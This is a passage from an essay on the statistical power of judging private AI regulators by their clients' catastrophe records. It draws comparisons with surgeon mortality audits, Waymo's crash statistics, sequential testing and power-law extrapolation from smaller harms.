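| 4–0 | 6.25% | 41% |
| 5–0 | 3.1% | 33% |

A comparison of two regulators needs at least five catastrophes to reach significance at the 5% level. With four, the result would not be significant even if all of them happened under the same regulator. With five, all would happen under a regulator four times as dangerous as its rival only about a third of the time.

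These p-values are one-sided, so they suit an authority that suspected a particular regulator before the first catastrophe. If the authority would have been just as alarmed by the opposite split, it has to double them and then needs six catastrophes in a row.

Other tests require fewer catastrophes. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson describe a merchant who found no weed seeds in a sample of clover seed taken before shipping and three in a sample of the same size taken on arrival. The two-sided p-value is 25% on the binomial test but 8.8% on the test they propose. For a one-sided question, the 8.8% halves to 4.4%, so a 3–0 split would be significant. Their test estimates a common rate from the data and calculates how often two sources with that rate would differ by at least as much. This p-value is smaller because such sources would often produce too few events to differ that much.

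*Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Gu, Ng and colleagues) also finds the binomial test too cautious, and examines a common correction that counts only half the probability of the observed split. That correction would make a 4–0 split significant. Even a dozen events may not be enough to establish a difference. *exactci* (Fay, 2026) compares groups with 2 and 10 events and similar exposure, and gets a p-value of 4.2% or 6.1%, depending on which splits in the opposite direction count as equally extreme.

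Lawyers for a regulator about to lose its licence could find all this out, so the authority should choose its test before any catastrophes happen. The choice matters less than it seems, though, because the lax regulator in the running example has only about a 1 in 1,650 chance of having three or more catastrophes in its four years.

### Five regulators

With five equally good regulators, each catastrophe has a one in five chance of falling on any particular one. Two catastrophes will fall on the same regulator 20% of the time. The chance that three all fall on the same regulator, whichever it is, is

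5 × (1/5)^3 = 4%

With more regulators, three catastrophes can be enough for a significant result, because all three are less likely to happen under the same regulator by chance.

In the running example, though, the lax regulator accounts for half the market's expected catastrophes, so the chance that all three occur under it is (1/2)^3, or 12.5%. Even after three catastrophes, the authority would fail to identify the lax regulator seven times in eight. There is also a 0.8% chance that all three occur under the same rigorous regulator.

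A fourth catastrophe makes the test weaker. One regulator would have at least three of the four about 14% of the time by chance alone, so the authority could raise the alarm only if one regulator had all four. The lax regulator would have all four only 6% of the time. With 23 catastrophes, the authority could raise the alarm when one regulator had ten or more. This would keep the false alarm rate below 5%, and the lax regulator would have at least ten about 80% of the time.

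### Eighty per cent power

Researchers often aim for 80% power. A short calculation gives the number of catastrophes this requires for two regulators.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, μ, so a regulator with more catastrophes also has a noisier count. Taking the square root of each count roughly removes this dependence on the mean. Close to μ, adding one to the count adds about 1/(2√μ) to its square root, so the variance of the square root is about μ × (1/(2√μ))² = 1/4, whatever μ is. The difference between two independent square roots has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about 1/√2, or 0.71.

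To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the authority should raise the alarm only if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. Writing μ_L and μ_R for the lax and rigorous regulators' expected numbers of catastrophes, the requirement is

√μ_L − √μ_R = (1.645 + 0.842) / √2 ≈ 1.76

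Substituting μ_L = r × μ_R, solving for μ_R and adding the two means gives the total number of catastrophes, N:

N ≈ 3.09 × (r + 1) / (√r − 1)²

The catastrophe rate has dropped out, leaving only the ratio. Exact binomial calculations show how good the approximation is.

| Ratio of the rates | Catastrophes needed (formula) | Exact cut-off for an alarm | Exact power | Smallest total with at least 80% exact power |
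|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 34 | 77% | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 79.8% | 18 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 84% | 8 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of catastrophes needed for the smaller ratios, but it is close enough for planning. Gu and colleagues tested a refined version, which adds 3/8 to each count before taking the square root, and judged it the most reliable of the five normal approximations they compared.

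The exact power rises unevenly because catastrophes come in whole numbers. With a ratio of 4, for example, going from 16 catastrophes to 17 raises the cut-off from 12 to 13 and lowers the power to 76%. Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, proves that power never falls as the total grows if borderline cases are decided at random. But no authority could use such a test to revoke licences, because some of its decisions would depend on a random draw.

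A larger difference between regulators reduces the number of catastrophes needed, but the binomial test always requires at least five. With exactly five, the lax regulator would have to be about 22 times as dangerous as the rigorous one for the authority to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The same arithmetic applies to engineering failures, which happen more often. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson discuss an aircraft component expected to fail 4 times per 100 flying hours and a replacement expected to fail half as often. With the old component on 20 planes and the new one on 10, the binomial test needs about 3,040 flying hours in total for 90% power. That implies about 100 failures, but each plane has to fly for only about 100 hours.

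The authority could also relax the 5% level, which is a convention of scientific research and was not designed for licensing. If it tolerated a 20% false alarm rate, the formula would require about seven catastrophes instead of 16 when the ratio is 4. But the authority would then wrongly accuse up to one in five rigorous regulators, and seven catastrophes would still mean at least 350 people killed or seriously injured, or billions of dollars in damage.

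### A missing difference

No split of four catastrophes between two regulators can produce a significant difference on the binomial test. If the split is 3–1, for example, the p-value is 31%, and the regulator with three catastrophes could truthfully say that there is no significant difference between them. But it could have said the same however the four were split.

A confidence interval, the range of ratios consistent with the data, is more informative. For a 3–1 split, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 157, so the first regulator could be about a quarter as dangerous as the second or more than 150 times as dangerous. If the authority treated "no significant difference" as "equally safe", it would draw a strong conclusion from almost no information.

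Hospital death rates show how this goes wrong. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes research on hospitals that had reported no deaths from particular operations. Their later death rates were similar to those of other hospitals for colon cancer surgery (6.0% against 6.6%) and for repairing the main abdominal artery (6.3% against 5.8%), but significantly higher for pancreatic cancer surgery (11.2% against 8.7%). These hospitals had also done fewer operations, which is probably why many of them had reported no deaths.

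### Testing every regulator

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If the authority tests five rigorous regulators separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Comparing every pair of regulators would take ten tests and raise the risk further. The earlier calculation for three catastrophes avoids this problem because it multiplies by five, to account for the catastrophes clustering at any one of the five regulators.

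The problem gets worse as more regulators are compared. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) note in *Individual surgeon mortality rates* that a surgeon with an exactly average death rate has a 2.5% chance of landing above the usual upper limit. At that rate, a check on the 742 British colon cancer surgeons in their data would flag about 19 even if all of them were average.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of five regulators faces a 1% test. This protects the rigorous regulators from false alarms but also makes the lax one harder to catch. According to *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a surgeon who performs 50 pancreatic operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average before anyone could call it abnormal.

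Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second bad result. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* recommends this for checking how often individual radiologists in England refer patients for further care. If each quarterly check has a 5% false alarm rate and the quarters are independent, requiring two consecutive breaches reduces that rate to 0.25%. This is practical when each radiologist writes at least 125 reports a quarter. A licensing authority could seldom apply the same rule to private regulators, because it would need two separate runs of catastrophes and even one would be rare.

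The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks multiple comparisons matter much less in a multilevel model, which estimates all the regulators together. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, a reply to Lakens (2025), he still defends correcting for multiple comparisons in other settings.

### When a weak test does find something

An authority that gets a significant result from a test with low power has probably overestimated the difference between regulators. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two errors that become common when power is low. A type S (sign) error is a significant result that points in the wrong direction. A type M (magnitude) error is a significant result that misstates the size of the difference. They measure type M error by dividing the average size of significant estimates by the true size.

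With 80% power, the average exaggeration for normally distributed estimates is only 12%, and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

Their main example is a 2007 paper that used an American survey of 2,972 people. It found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else, and the difference was statistically significant. But other research on the sex ratio at birth suggested that any true difference would be well under one percentage point, and the standard error in this survey was 3.3 points. To be significant, an estimate had to be at least 6.5 points, many times larger than any plausible difference. If the true difference was 0.3 points, significant estimates would be 25 times too large on average, and about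 40% of them would have the wrong sign.

The same thing happens in comparisons between regulators. If two regulators have eight catastrophes between them, only a 7–1 or 8–0 split is statistically significant. Suppose the lax regulator is actually twice as dangerous as its rival. The test will detect the difference about 20% of the time, and whenever it does, the lax regulator will appear at least seven times as dangerous. An authority that set penalties in proportion to the apparent difference would punish it far too heavily.

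Sign errors, which here mean accusing the wrong regulator, are a bigger danger when there are five regulators. Suppose one regulator is twice as dangerous as each of the others, and the authority raises the alarm if all three catastrophes occur under the same regulator. The chance that all three occur under the lax regulator is (1/3)^3, or 3.7%. The chance that they all occur under the same rigorous regulator is 4 × (1/6)^3, or 1.9%. A third of the alarms would therefore accuse a rigorous regulator. If the lax regulator is four times as dangerous as each of the others, the proportion falls to about 6%.

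*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues, argues that researchers should report the critical effect size instead of these errors. The critical effect size is the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. For eight catastrophes, it is a 7–1 split, and stating this in advance would warn everyone that only a huge apparent difference could reach significance.

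The paper also recommends testing whether the difference between two regulators exceeds a minimum worth caring about, instead of whether there is any difference. That seems sensible for licensing, since no two regulators are exactly equal and a small gap would hardly justify revoking a license. But it takes more catastrophes to show that one regulator is more than twice as dangerous as another. The authority would need an 8–0 split instead of 5–0.

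Gelman replies that he rarely uses type S and M calculations in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by statistical significance, but still recommends them to people who do select that way. His recommendation would apply to a licensing authority that acted only on significant differences.

### Hospitals and surgeons

Medicine has tried to judge providers by deaths for decades, and it has far more deaths to work with. In *Surgical mortality as an indicator of hospital quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) examined seven operations for which a US government agency had recommended death rates as a measure of hospital quality. They used national death rates and hospital caseloads from a large sample of American hospital records for 2000 to calculate how many operations a hospital would have to perform for a death rate twice the national average to be reliably detectable,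 and how many hospitals performed that many in three years.

| Operation | Minimum caseload | Hospitals that reached it in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part or all of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Heart surgery on children | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of the abdominal aorta | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary artery bypass | 219 | 90% |
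| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Bypass surgery was the only operation for which most hospitals had the minimum caseload. That minimum is about 40 times as high for hip replacement as for craniotomy, but the expected number of deaths is similar. At the national death rates of 10.7% for craniotomy and 0.3% for hip replacement, a hospital with the minimum caseload would expect about seven deaths from craniotomy and eight from hip replacement. For hospitals and regulators alike, the statistical power of a comparison depends on the number of bad events, and a safer activity needs more exposure to produce them. In the running example, a rigorous regulator would expect only 0.04 catastrophes.

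Comparing two regulators would also be harder than judging these hospitals. Dimick and colleagues compared each hospital with a national average, which has almost no random error because it is based on a huge number of patients. No such benchmark exists for AI catastrophes.

Individual surgeons are harder to judge than hospitals. In June 2013, the English National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons' patients. Kate Walker and colleagues soon examined in *The Lancet* whether these rates could identify bad surgeons in heart surgery, hip fracture surgery, bowel cancer surgery, and operations to remove the oesophagus or stomach. They defined poor performance as a death rate twice the national rate and used a 5% significance level, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*.

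*Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that heart surgeons typically perform about 100 operations a year, but bowel cancer surgeons only about ten. That is a tenth of the number needed for even a 60% chance of detecting a poor performer. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons had done enough heart or hip fracture operations for poor performance to show, compared with 17% for bowel cancer surgery and 9% for removal of the oesophagus or stomach. Walker warned that low volumes lead to "false complacency", because a bad surgeon with few patients will usually have an unremarkable death rate.

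Harrison and colleagues later checked the published figures and found much the same. The median colon cancer surgeon had performed 55 operations in three years, and the national death rate was 3%, which gave about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients died at three times that rate. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, in which fewer than one patient in a thousand dies, they thought a surgeon was unlikely to do enough operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting even a death rate five times the national rate.

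American data on surgeons show a similar pattern. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a study of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals that used seven outcome measures over 30 months. The median reliability was 0.1, so only about a tenth of the variation between physicians' scores reflected real differences between them.

More data makes outliers easier to detect, but statistical methods can still disagree about which institutions are outliers. *Accuracy of site benchmarking in clinical quality registries of varying size* simulates medical registries and measures how accurately statistical methods flag outliers, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. For rare outcomes, accuracy rose from about 70% with 10 patients per clinician to about 85% with 250. *Choosing an Appropriate Outlier‐Detection Method When Comparing Institutional Performances in Clinical Audits* compares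 methods on 88 British hospitals that performed a common heart procedure, with a median of 70 deaths per hospital. One method flagged four unusual hospitals, two of them unusually bad, while another flagged five more with unusually low death rates.

Walker's team suggested judging surgeons by outcomes more common than death, and reporting on whole surgical teams or hospitals where individual surgeons had too few patients. A licensing authority could similarly count lesser incidents. Combining the records of all five regulators would be less useful, because the authority could not use the combined record to decide whose licence to revoke.

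## How many years of observation that takes

When one regulator is four times as dangerous as another, the authority must observe about 16 catastrophes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the running example, the lax regulator and one rigorous rival would together have a catastrophe every 20 years on average, so observing 16 would take more than three centuries.

The square-root calculation behind the 16 also gives the time directly. A regulator's expected number of catastrophes is its rate multiplied by the time, so √μ = √λ × √T. Substituting this for each regulator and solving for T gives

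T = (z_α + z_β)² / [2 × (√λ_L − √λ_R)²]

Here z_α depends on the false alarm rate that the authority will tolerate (1.645 for 5%), and z_β on the power it wants (0.842 for 80%). For rates of 0.04 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.1, so

T = 2.487² / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 310 years

Both regulators would have to stay in business, unchanged, for all of that time.

Even an authority that tolerated a 20% false alarm rate would wait about 140 years. Without relaxing that rate, an authority that knew the rigorous regulator's catastrophe rate in advance would halve its wait to about 155 years, because only the lax regulator's record would be subject to chance. An authority that watched all five regulators without knowing which was lax would need 23 catastrophes for similar statistical power, which would take about 290 years across the whole market.

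The number of catastrophes needed depends on the ratio of the two rates, but the waiting time also depends on how high the rates are. If both rates are ten times lower, the wait is ten times longer.

| Rigorous regulator's rate | Lax regulator twice as dangerous | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 18,000 years | 3,100 years | 660 years |
| One per century | 1,800 years | 310 years | 66 years |
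| One per decade | 180 years | 31 years | 6.6 years |
| One per year | 18 years | 3.1 years | 8 months |

The figures in the last column are rough because they correspond to only seven or eight catastrophes. Even so, only two of the periods in the table are short enough for a four-year study, and in both cases the *rigorous* regulator has a catastrophe every year.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

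The authority does not have to fix the length of its study in advance. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing, in which the tester examines the evidence as it arrives and stops once it is strong enough. In his best-known version, the tester chooses two limits for the likelihood ratio, such as 10 to 1 in favour of laxity and 10 to 1 in favour of rigour, and keeps observing until the ratio reaches one of them.

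If an authority ran an ordinary 5% test every year, each test would add a new chance of a false alarm. Wald's method limits the total chance, so a rigorous regulator has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching the limit for laxity, however long the authority watches. This is because any record that favours laxity by 10 to 1 is, by definition, ten times as probable under a lax regulator as under a rigorous one. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 under a lax regulator, so they add up to at most a tenth under a rigorous one.

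For a single regulator in the running example, the likelihood ratio in favour of laxity after k catastrophes in T years is

4^k × e^(−0.03T)

Each catastrophe multiplies the ratio by four, and each year that passes reduces it by about 3%. A clean record reaches 10 to 1 in favour of rigour after

T = ln 10 / 0.03 ≈ 77 years

A rigorous regulator has only a 46% chance of going that long without a catastrophe, and each catastrophe adds another 46 years to the wait. On average, the test would take about 120 years to classify a rigorous regulator.

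Wald's method can expose a lax regulator sooner than it can clear a rigorous one. Two catastrophes within the first 16 years, or three within 62, would be enough to reach 10 to 1 in favour of laxity. But a lax regulator has only a 13% chance of two catastrophes in its first 16 years, and the average wait for a verdict on it is about 90 years. That is much faster than a fixed-length test with similar error rates, which would take about 200 years, but still too slow to be useful here. In the four years of the running example, the method has about a 1% chance of exposing the lax regulator and no chance of clearing any regulator.

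This is also a generous version of the problem, since the authority has to know both rates to calculate the ratio.

### If catastrophes were common

These long waits follow from the assumption that even a lax regulator's clients rarely cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the lax regulator's clients caused one every two years on average (λ = 0.5), while each rigorous regulator's clients still averaged one per century. A clean record would then favour rigour by 10 to 1 after 4.7 years (ln 10 / 0.49).

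Part of that improvement comes from the larger ratio between the regulators' rates, which is now 50 instead of four. But if the rigorous regulator's rate rose too, keeping the ratio at four, the wait would still be only about six years.

If the lax regulator averaged 0.5 catastrophes a year and each rigorous one 0.01, judging regulators by results would work fairly well. The lax regulator would have an 86% chance of at least one catastrophe in four years, compared with 4% for each rigorous one. The first catastrophe in the market would happen under the lax regulator 93% of the time. So the argument against catastrophe records applies to rare events. It does not count against outcome-based licensing in general, or against Hadfield and Clark's examples of car accidents and bank transactions.

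People who disagree about how dangerous AI is should therefore also disagree about how useful a clean record would be. Four clean years are about seven times as probable under a regulator with a rate of 0.01 as under one with a rate of 0.5, which is decent evidence that a regulator is not dreadful. But the same four years are almost no help in telling a rate of 0.01 from a rate of 0.04, and the authority does not know which comparison applies.

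### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an example of an AI system with plenty of measured exposure. The best-known calculation of how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety is in *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% lower death rate with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, and showing a 5% lower rate would take 215 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

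Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in a paper on redundancy in AI perception systems, reached a similar conclusion from German data. They estimated that human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres per death. Labelling enough camera images to test directly whether a car's perception meets a stricter standard than this would cost at least €1.16 trillion.

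They then examined a possible shortcut. Suppose a car crashes only if two separate perception systems fail at once, and each fails once in 10,000 kilometres. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail together once in 100 million kilometres. Testers could establish this with about 37,000 kilometres of driving per system, instead of 300 million for the whole car. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks, even the most different networks tended to make mistakes on the same images, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. At that correlation, the two systems in the example would fail together about once in 17,000 kilometres. For the same reason, a licensing authority should be wary if someone multiplies a developer's small chance of missing a danger by its regulator's small chance of missing it.

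Google's project, now the robotaxi service Waymo, has since reached that mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it has published.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
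|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in them.

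Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80%, roughly as they have reduced injuries, they would need about 580 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing that they beat the 2013 national rate. Waymo (2026) put its total at a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

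A record of no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety, as Waymo's results for individual cities show. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. In Los Angeles, average human drivers would be expected to have about ten over the same distance, and their chance of having none is less than 1 in 10,000. In Austin, they would be expected to have between three and four, with about a 3% chance of none. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, they would be expected to have about two, with a 15% chance of none.

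A company has an interest in such figures, so independent confirmation matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 4% higher than the human rate.

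The study could not compare Waymo with its competitors. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its mileage, so outsiders could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but does not show how often each company's cars crash. A licensing authority that counted catastrophes without recording how much AI activity each regulator oversaw could not calculate rates either.

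Comparisons also depend on the benchmark. Impact NYC reported that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo compares itself with all drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk ones, and says there are no suitable public data on taxi drivers. Because Waymo has only about three serious crashes on record, its true rate could plausibly be almost three times the observed rate. That higher rate would still be far below Waymo's benchmark, but a comparison with a safer group of drivers would be much less certain.

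Waymo can shorten its wait by putting more cars on the road. A licensing authority with five regulators gets five regulator-years of observation each year, and it cannot sensibly license hundreds more to improve its statistics. It could instead measure exposure by the billions of questions that a client's model would answer, but this would enlarge the denominator without adding any catastrophes to compare.

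### Records that age

A 77-year record is useful only if the regulator at the end still resembles the one at the beginning. Driverless cars have a version of this problem already. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a constant crash rate suits an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, whereas developers keep updating their cars during testing. A fatal failure would force a redesign, which could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. (They also show how strong evidence from before the road tests can reduce the mileage required.)

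The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of their paper, uses the phrase "invariance of everything" for the assumption that all past evidence remains relevant. The contributor defends calculations that make this assumption because they test whether a claim would hold up even in the best possible conditions. By the same reasoning, the 310 years for two private regulators is a minimum.

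Waymo combines miles from all its software versions, partly because splitting them up would reduce statistical power. It adds that recent miles dominate the total, which is a fair defence. The company is growing so quickly that about four-fifths of its driverless miles date from after 2024. Recent years do not dominate a private regulator's record, because each new year adds no more exposure than the last.

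A simple way to allow for ageing is to give the record a half-life. If evidence loses half its relevance every h years, then a year of observation from s years ago counts as 2^(−s/h) of a year now. Adding up all past years, however far back they go, gives a total of

h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44h

The authority can never accumulate more effective observation than this. With a half-life of two years, even a regulator that has operated for a century has an effective record of less than three years.

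| Half-life | Maximum effective observation | Strongest possible likelihood ratio for rigour from a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.04 to 1 |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 1.09 to 1 |
| 4 years | 5.8 years | 1.19 to 1 |
| 10 years | 14.4 years | 1.54 to 1 |

The last column uses the rates from the running example, where reaching 10 to 1 would require a half-life of at least 53 years. Rapid ageing can also limit the evidence in the easier case, where a lax regulator has a catastrophe every two years. With a half-life of two years, even an endless clean record could not favour rigour by more than about 4 to 1.

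Any figure for the half-life is a guess. The leading AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a regulator's work from two years ago concerns models that have mostly been replaced. The half-life could still be longer than the year or less this might suggest, because the authority wants to compare regulators, and a change that affects all of them equally does not hurt the comparison. If new models doubled every regulator's catastrophe rate, the lax one would still be four times as dangerous as the others. The record goes out of date only as the differences between regulators change, for example because one that was good at testing chatbots turns out to be bad at testing agents.

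Some of those differences may last a long time. A regulator willing to tell a paying client that its model is unsafe may still be willing several generations of models later. A half-life of a few years therefore seems more plausible than one of a few months, but a half-life close to 53 years seems implausible.

With a half-life of one year, Connecticut's three-and-a-half-year pilot would end with about 1.3 years of effective observation per regulator. That figure could never exceed 1.44 years, so extending the pilot to collect a longer record would be almost pointless.

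Regulators also change. A small organisation might lose its best testers to a developer that pays more, or get a new owner who wants higher profits. Clients can switch regulators, so one with an excellent record for overseeing a cautious company might become responsible for a reckless one. Regulators are also supposed to change their methods, since the FRONTIER Act would take away the licence of one whose methods became obsolete. As a regulator updates its tests to keep up with AI, its old results become less useful for judging the tests it runs now.

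A bad record also becomes weaker evidence about a regulator as it ages. After a catastrophe, a regulator might replace its managers, rewrite its tests and argue that its record belongs to an organisation that no longer exists. This could well be true. But a regulator with ten clean years is unlikely to point out that most of them are out of date. The authority should choose a half-life for old evidence before it knows which regulators the choice will favour, and apply it to both clean years and catastrophes.

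## Combining records across regulators, countries and kinds of harm

A licensing authority that cannot wait for more catastrophes can try to get more data by combining records, which statisticians call pooling. It could add up the records of several regulators, include records from other countries, or count smaller harms and other kinds of harm alongside catastrophes. However, the larger data set may measure something other than how rigorous each regulator is.

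### All five regulators together

Five regulators operating for four years accumulate 20 regulator-years. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20 = 0.15 catastrophes per regulator-year, compared with 0.75 for one regulator's record alone.

The tighter bound applies only to the average. The clean record rules out a total of more than 0.75 catastrophes a year across the whole market, whatever each regulator's share. All five regulators could have a rate of 0.15, or one could have a rate of 0.75 and the other four almost zero. So the bound on any particular regulator is still 0.75, as it was before pooling.

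A legislature deciding whether to extend a pilot may want to know the average, but even the average takes a long time to estimate. The market would need 15 years without a catastrophe to show that the average is below 0.04, and therefore that the regulators cannot all be as bad as the lax one in the running example. In that example, the chance of going 15 years without a catastrophe is 30%.

Adding the records together like this is complete pooling. The authority could instead use partial pooling, which mixes each regulator's own record with the average:

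estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the regulator's own record is more reliable. Suppose one of the five regulators has a catastrophe in the four years, so its own rate is 0.25 a year and the average across all five is 0.05. With w = 0.1, the estimate is 0.07 for that regulator and 0.045 for each of the others. These estimates are more believable than the raw rates of 0.25 and zero. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage, and they can use a hierarchical (or multilevel) model to calculate how strong it should be. But shrinkage still gives regulators with equally long clean records the same estimate.

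### Several countries

Combining records across countries can keep each regulator's record separate, provided that the same regulators work in each country. If a lax and a rigorous regulator both operated in ten similar countries, with separate clients in each, each regulator would accumulate ten years of exposure every year. The comparison that takes 310 years in one country would then take 31. Finishing it within the four years of the running example would require 78 countries.

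Few countries have a frontier developer, and those developers sell the same models everywhere. A model used in ten countries is still one model checked by one regulator, so a flaw in it gives the authority one test of that regulator, not ten. Licences in more countries would therefore add much less information than their number suggests.

The countries would also need comparable rules. A regulator whose record includes every incident above $10 million will look worse than one whose record includes only those above $1 billion, and Connecticut's pilot shows that even regulators in a single state can end up with different lists of harms. If the most ambitious developers were concentrated in one country, its regulators would have riskier clients, which would also distort the comparison.

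If each country has its own regulators, adding up the records by country compares national systems. That could help a government choose between private regulation and some other policy, but not decide which regulator's licence to revoke.

### Small harms as a guide to large ones

Small harms are more common than large ones, so an authority could lower the threshold and count those. How many more events it gets depends on the shape of the distribution. In many fields, the sizes of the largest events roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events larger than x is proportional to

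x^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100, for example from $1 billion of damage to $10 million, multiplies the number of events counted by 100^α. That is 100 times as many if α is 1, about 40 times as many if α is 0.8, and about 250 times as many if α is 1.2.

In the running example, this would transform the comparison between the lax regulator and a rigorous one.

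| Exponent | Events above $10 million for each one above $1 billion | Lax regulator's events per year | Rigorous regulator's events per year | Years needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | 250 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The authority can make this comparison without knowing the exponent, as long as it is the same for both regulators, because the lax one then has four times as many events at every threshold. The authority does need the exponent to turn a count of small harms into a catastrophe rate. A regulator whose clients cause four $10 million events a year could have a catastrophe rate of 0.1, 0.04 or 0.016, depending on which row of the table is right.

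Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this kind of reasoning to terrorism. From a record of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, they removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001 and used the rest to estimate how likely an attack of that size had been. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next largest killed about 500.

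They found that a power law with an exponent of 1.4 fitted attacks with at least ten deaths well. (They give the exponent as 2.4 because they describe the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size, which falls one power faster.) A rough version of their calculation starts with the 1,100 attacks, about 8% of the total, that killed ten or more people. Attacks that kill at least 275 times that many should be 275^1.4, or about 2,600, times as rare. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 1,100 / 2,600 = 0.42, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.42), or about a third.

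Clauset and Woodard's full calculation gave a probability of 30%, or 35% when they estimated from the data where the power law begins. Two other curves with thinner tails fitted the data about as well but gave 19% and 11%. Once they allowed for uncertainty within each model, the plausible range ran from 6% to 67%. With data on more than 13,000 attacks, they could show that an attack on this scale was not a freak event, but its probability remained uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

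Their method assumes that attacks are independent and that the process producing them does not change, an assumption they call unlikely to be accurate in the long term. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) notes that other statisticians questioned both the choice of tail model and the assumption of independence. More encouragingly, the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8% while the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. Extrapolating from small events to large ones requires only that this kind of ratio stays stable, so it can still work when the overall rate changes a lot.

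Wars have an even heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Their estimates imply an exponent of about 0.65. An exponent that low would make the average size of a war infinite if the world's population did not limit it. Lowering the casualty threshold by a factor of 100 would yield only 20 times as many events.

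A heavy tail makes averages misleading because the largest possible events have usually not happened yet. Past conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, averaged about 18 million casualties. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is about 37 million after adjusting for the missing part of the tail. With other thresholds, their estimate was 1.9 to 2.9 times the observed average.

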